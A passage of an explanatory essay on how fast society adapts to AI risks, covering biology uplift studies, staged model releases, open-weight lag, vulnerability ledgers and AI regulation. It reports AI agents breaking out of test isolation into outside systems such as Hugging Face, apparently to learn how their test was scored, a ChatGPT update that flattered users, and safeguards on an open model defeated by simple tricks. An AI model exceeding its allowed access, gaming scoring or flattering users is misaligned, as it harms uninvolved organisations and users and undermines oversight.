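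A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that bad advice was also to blame. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials for one task, and only 12 of them completed it. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The success rate was 41% when measured against those 29, compared with 21% for all 56. The higher figure may overstate how easy the practical work was, because people who avoided the early mistakes were probably more capable in other ways too.

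According to Rodriguez and colleagues, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered the participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. Robots may also take over some of the practical work. In a test for *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to perform a routine DNA procedure, and the robot succeeded in all three attempts. Three successes are too few to show that the method is reliable, since the true success rate could be as low as 37%.

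AI companies have become less confident that their models are harmless when it comes to chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of this kind, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the more capable Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

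None of this shows how much the 2026 models would help a beginner in a real laboratory. The AI company Reflection is starting laboratory trials, but the 20 participants in the study reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) only wrote plans. Half used Reflection's Beam model and half used a rival, Kimi K3. One person in the Kimi group earned about 85% of that group's total score. An attack might need only one unusually capable person, so the average user's results are a poor measure of the danger.

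That person might already be a trained scientist. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A company can block people this way only when they use the model through its own service. If someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see what they ask.

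Practical obstacles still protect people, and they don't depend on how many people use AI. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Defenders can use AI to design vaccines, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them while the disease was spreading.

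### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems while the companies were testing the models' hacking abilities. The organisations were not taking part in the tests, and no customer had asked the models to attack them.

The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

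In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its system card.

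Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. They could answer that a test is also a kind of deployment, since someone has to run the model and give it access to a computer. Their assumption would then be consistent with these incidents, but slow adoption by hospitals and courts would be a much weaker guide to the risk, because AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models and can use a new one before announcing it.

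Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that use inside the company is more likely than outside use to lead to catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The break-ins did far less damage than such a catastrophe would, and they don't show that most everyday harm from AI happens before release.

Drug trials limit harm because an experimental drug can injure only the people who take it. But if an AI agent's isolation fails during a test, the agent can reach people who never agreed to take part, so even a small test could harm many people. The extent of the harm depends on how well the developer has contained the agent and how quickly someone notices if it escapes.

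Safeguards can also fail outside public use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against requests about biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Counting Anthropic's customers would not have revealed the gap, because the contractors were not customers. The gap does not prove that anyone misused the model.

### One update for every user

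Even harm to ordinary users can appear without a slow early period. Chatbots usually run on the developer's computers, so the company can replace the model for every user within hours. A fault in a new version of ChatGPT can therefore reach all of its users at once, even though the product took years to gain them.

On April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering. The chatbot also encouraged users' anger and supported their impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later.

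OpenAI corrected the fault within days, whereas Vioxx stayed on sale for 45 months after trials had revealed its danger. Central control had spread the fault, but it also let OpenAI remove it without asking anyone to return a product. Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was obvious. An update that made advice about medicines slightly worse would have been much harder to notice, and researchers would have had few people still using the old version for comparison.

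OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other measurements also looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have paid more attention to the testers. The staged release had kept early exposure small, as the slow-adoption explanation requires, but the company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

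Withdrawing an update doesn't always undo its effects. In July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for days. Similarly, if a faulty update led AI agents with access to people's accounts to send private files to the wrong people, restoring the old model would stop further mistakes but would not get the files back.

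## How fast defences and rules follow AI

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it controlled every copy of the model. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. If such a model helps criminals, the response lag depends on how quickly the organisations they might target repair their defences and lawmakers pass rules.

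### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation to AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping staff contact details private. As a defence, the company can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few employees open sensitive files. A remedy limits the damage after a break-in. For example, a hospital can switch to backup power after hackers shut down the electricity grid.

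Developers can also train the AI model itself to refuse harmful requests, or limit who may use it. Bernardi and colleagues support such limits but expect them to weaken as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. A government can inspect a handful of large developers but not thousands of small ones. Safeguards are also cheap to remove once a model's weights have been downloaded, and weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered the model to researchers.

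Falling costs weaken only some limits on AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates rules for the most advanced models from rules for a fixed level of ability. Governments can track the enormous computing clusters that the most advanced models still need. But someone who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and such a model gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and governments have to watch every landowner.

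### How long the buffer lasts

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's arrival in the leading models and its spread to widely available ones. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

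For hacking, recent estimates of the buffer range from four to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government body CAISI, put that Chinese model about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall.

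In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry tested its successor, GLM-5.3, in October and found a longer gap of 6-7 months. This doesn't show that the buffer grew over the summer, since the tests were different. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models has averaged four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before December 3. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so two people who measure it a month apart can get quite different answers.

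The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions but only four to six on public ones. Some open models may have seen the public questions in training, which would make the gap look shorter than it is. Raschka notes that AI companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap would then be longer, but this would help defenders only if the companies shared those models or told defenders what was coming.

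### Finding flaws and fixing them

The best measurements of how defenders use such a buffer come from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the programme let defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

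Anthropic also looked for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and kept a public ledger of what it found. The table compares two counts of that ledger by the security company VulnCheck. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and a news report on it, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

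| Status | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Only 0.6% of the November findings were marked fixed, but this figure makes the repairs look worse than they were, because most of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explained that the company's staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. A fairer measure is the share of flaws marked fixed among those reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. That share fell from about 9% in September to about 4% in November, as the number of reports more than doubled and the number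 of fixes rose by 15.

At that pace, clearing the reported flaws would take more than 50 years, but the ledger is updated slowly and omits some repairs. Garrity notes that Anthropic published it in May and did not update it until September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, notes that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Developers often publish such an entry together with the fix, so the ledger probably misses some repairs even in open-source software.

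Not every reported flaw is a real danger. The maintainers of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. The ledger is good evidence that reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, but it doesn't show how many serious flaws remain unfixed.

Microsoft had more success with repairs. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft owns its code and pays engineers to repair it, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The figure shows that a rich company can speed up repairs a great deal, but not whether Microsoft is catching up, because it leaves out how many known flaws are still waiting. It also counts a trivial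 flaw the same as one that lets a stranger take over a computer, and doesn't measure how many customers installed the fixes.

Publishing a software fix can put customers who haven't yet installed it in more danger than before, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser before users had received the update. By contrast, recalling a faulty heater doesn't make the heaters still in people's homes more likely to catch fire.

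AI could help write the fixes as well, though it was not yet reliable in mid-2026. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom blocked every known route of attack without changing how the program worked, and some of their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. These six flaws were not typical, and newer models may do better. But as long as skilled engineers have to check each repair, their time will limit how fast defenders can fix the flaws AI finds.

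Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. So far, AI has let people identify software flaws much faster than they can complete the rest of the cycle.

### Releasing models in stages

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, 63 days after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. In those nine weeks, selected defenders searched for flaws, and Anthropic began publishing its ledger. Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The US government moved more slowly. Two weeks after the launch, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and its sister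 model, Mythos 5.

The buffer for this level of hacking ability ended in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, less than five months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues judged the two models similarly strong at building attacks and found that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in stressing the danger of open models. But Epoch AI's hacking index also gives the two models similar scores, 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. When VulnCheck made its first count about a week after the weights were published, more than 2,000 reported flaws were still not marked as fixed.

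Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages. It announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model 13 days before releasing it to the public. Two weeks may be enough to find a weak safeguard, but most organisations need longer to repair their software.

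A short trial is riskier with open weights because the developer can't reverse the final stage. AISI notes that releasing the weights permanently removes the developer's power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues' case for two-stage approval relied on that power. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic combined Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access in October.

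Developers also learn less about misuse from staged releases of AI models than doctors learn about side effects from drug trials. Patients in a trial have the disease the drug is meant to treat, so their reactions are a fair guide to how later patients will react. The trusted security companies that get early access to a model are the users least likely to commit crimes with it. Their work can give defenders a head start and show what the model can do, but not how criminals will use it.

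### A wait before building the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), in which an AI company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Without this wait, AI could do much of the research for a new model before anyone had properly examined the current one. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training.

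The proposed wait is about as long as the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. In Li Gan's rough example, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research takes about three months to halve the danger, so a 90-day wait would be long enough to do this once. But unlike the adaptive speed limits in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a fixed wait can't change in response to what the tests find, although the power to block training could make up for this.

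David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in December. This is a reasonable worry about the paperwork and testing, because Anthropic can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. It applies less to the wait, which would hurt most whichever company has the strongest model. If only American companies had to wait 90 days, they could lose nearly all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model. That is a stronger objection to a purely American rule than Amodei's possible motives are.

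### From first harm to binding rule

Some laws on AI have come quickly by historical standards. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect 22 months later, on January 1, 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The lag is almost three years if counted from March 2023, when newspapers reported a similar death in Belgium.

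The European Union's AI Act applies in steps. It banned a few uses in February 2025, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, though the power to fine those developers came a year later. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and welfare were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying most of these to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028.

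In welfare, rules for AI lag far behind the first harm. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a computer model to choose which families to check for childcare benefit fraud, and officials went on to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of parents. Harsh rules and careless officials were also to blame, so better rules for AI would have prevented only part of the harm.

| Harm | Counted from | Rule | Lag |
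|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share trading | Flash Crash, 2010 | Trading pauses, 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Elixir sulfanilamide | First reported deaths, 1937 | Federal drug law, 1938 | Under 1 year |
| Companion chatbots | Setzer's death, 2024 | California law, 2026 | 22 months |
| CFCs | Scientific warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Automated welfare checks | Dutch system, 2013 | EU AI Act, 2027 | 14 years |
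| Car design | One vehicle per ten people, 1922 | Federal standards, 1968 | 46 years |
| Leaded petrol | Factory deaths, 1924 | US reduction order, 1973 | 49 years |

California's response took 22 months, about as long as ChatGPT took to grow eightfold to October 2025. American driving took about 31 years to grow eightfold after 1922. By this measure, California responded quickly, but exposure still grew about as much in that time as it did in three decades with cars. The comparison is rough because most people don't use ChatGPT as a companion.

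Lawmakers sometimes act before harm occurs. Another California law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on the same day and makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it mainly requires disclosure and didn't prevent the break-in.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience rather than into restricting who can get dangerous models. Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls such restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, the restriction protects nobody. Resilience spreads defences across society, so one hospital's failure doesn't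 leave every other hospital exposed. Their original essay adds that if only a few companies are allowed to offer advanced AI, many products will depend on the same few models and share their faults.

They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that governments should improve cybersecurity instead of relying on export bans and mandatory safeguards. It predicts that everyone will one day be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

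The release of GLM-5.3 by a company in China supports the argument that restriction is brittle, since Anthropic's caution could not prevent it. But the ledger shows that resilience is hard to build even with a warning. Open-source maintainers received detailed, free reports of flaws in their software and still lacked the time to check and repair them. More money for maintainers would probably have made the restricted period more useful, and without that period attackers would have had the same abilities sooner. Toner supports short delays to gain time for defences, so her position allows for both restriction and resilience.

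Delay matters more against biological weapons, because defences take longer to build and a single attack could kill many people. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, and suggested stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. The model refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses.
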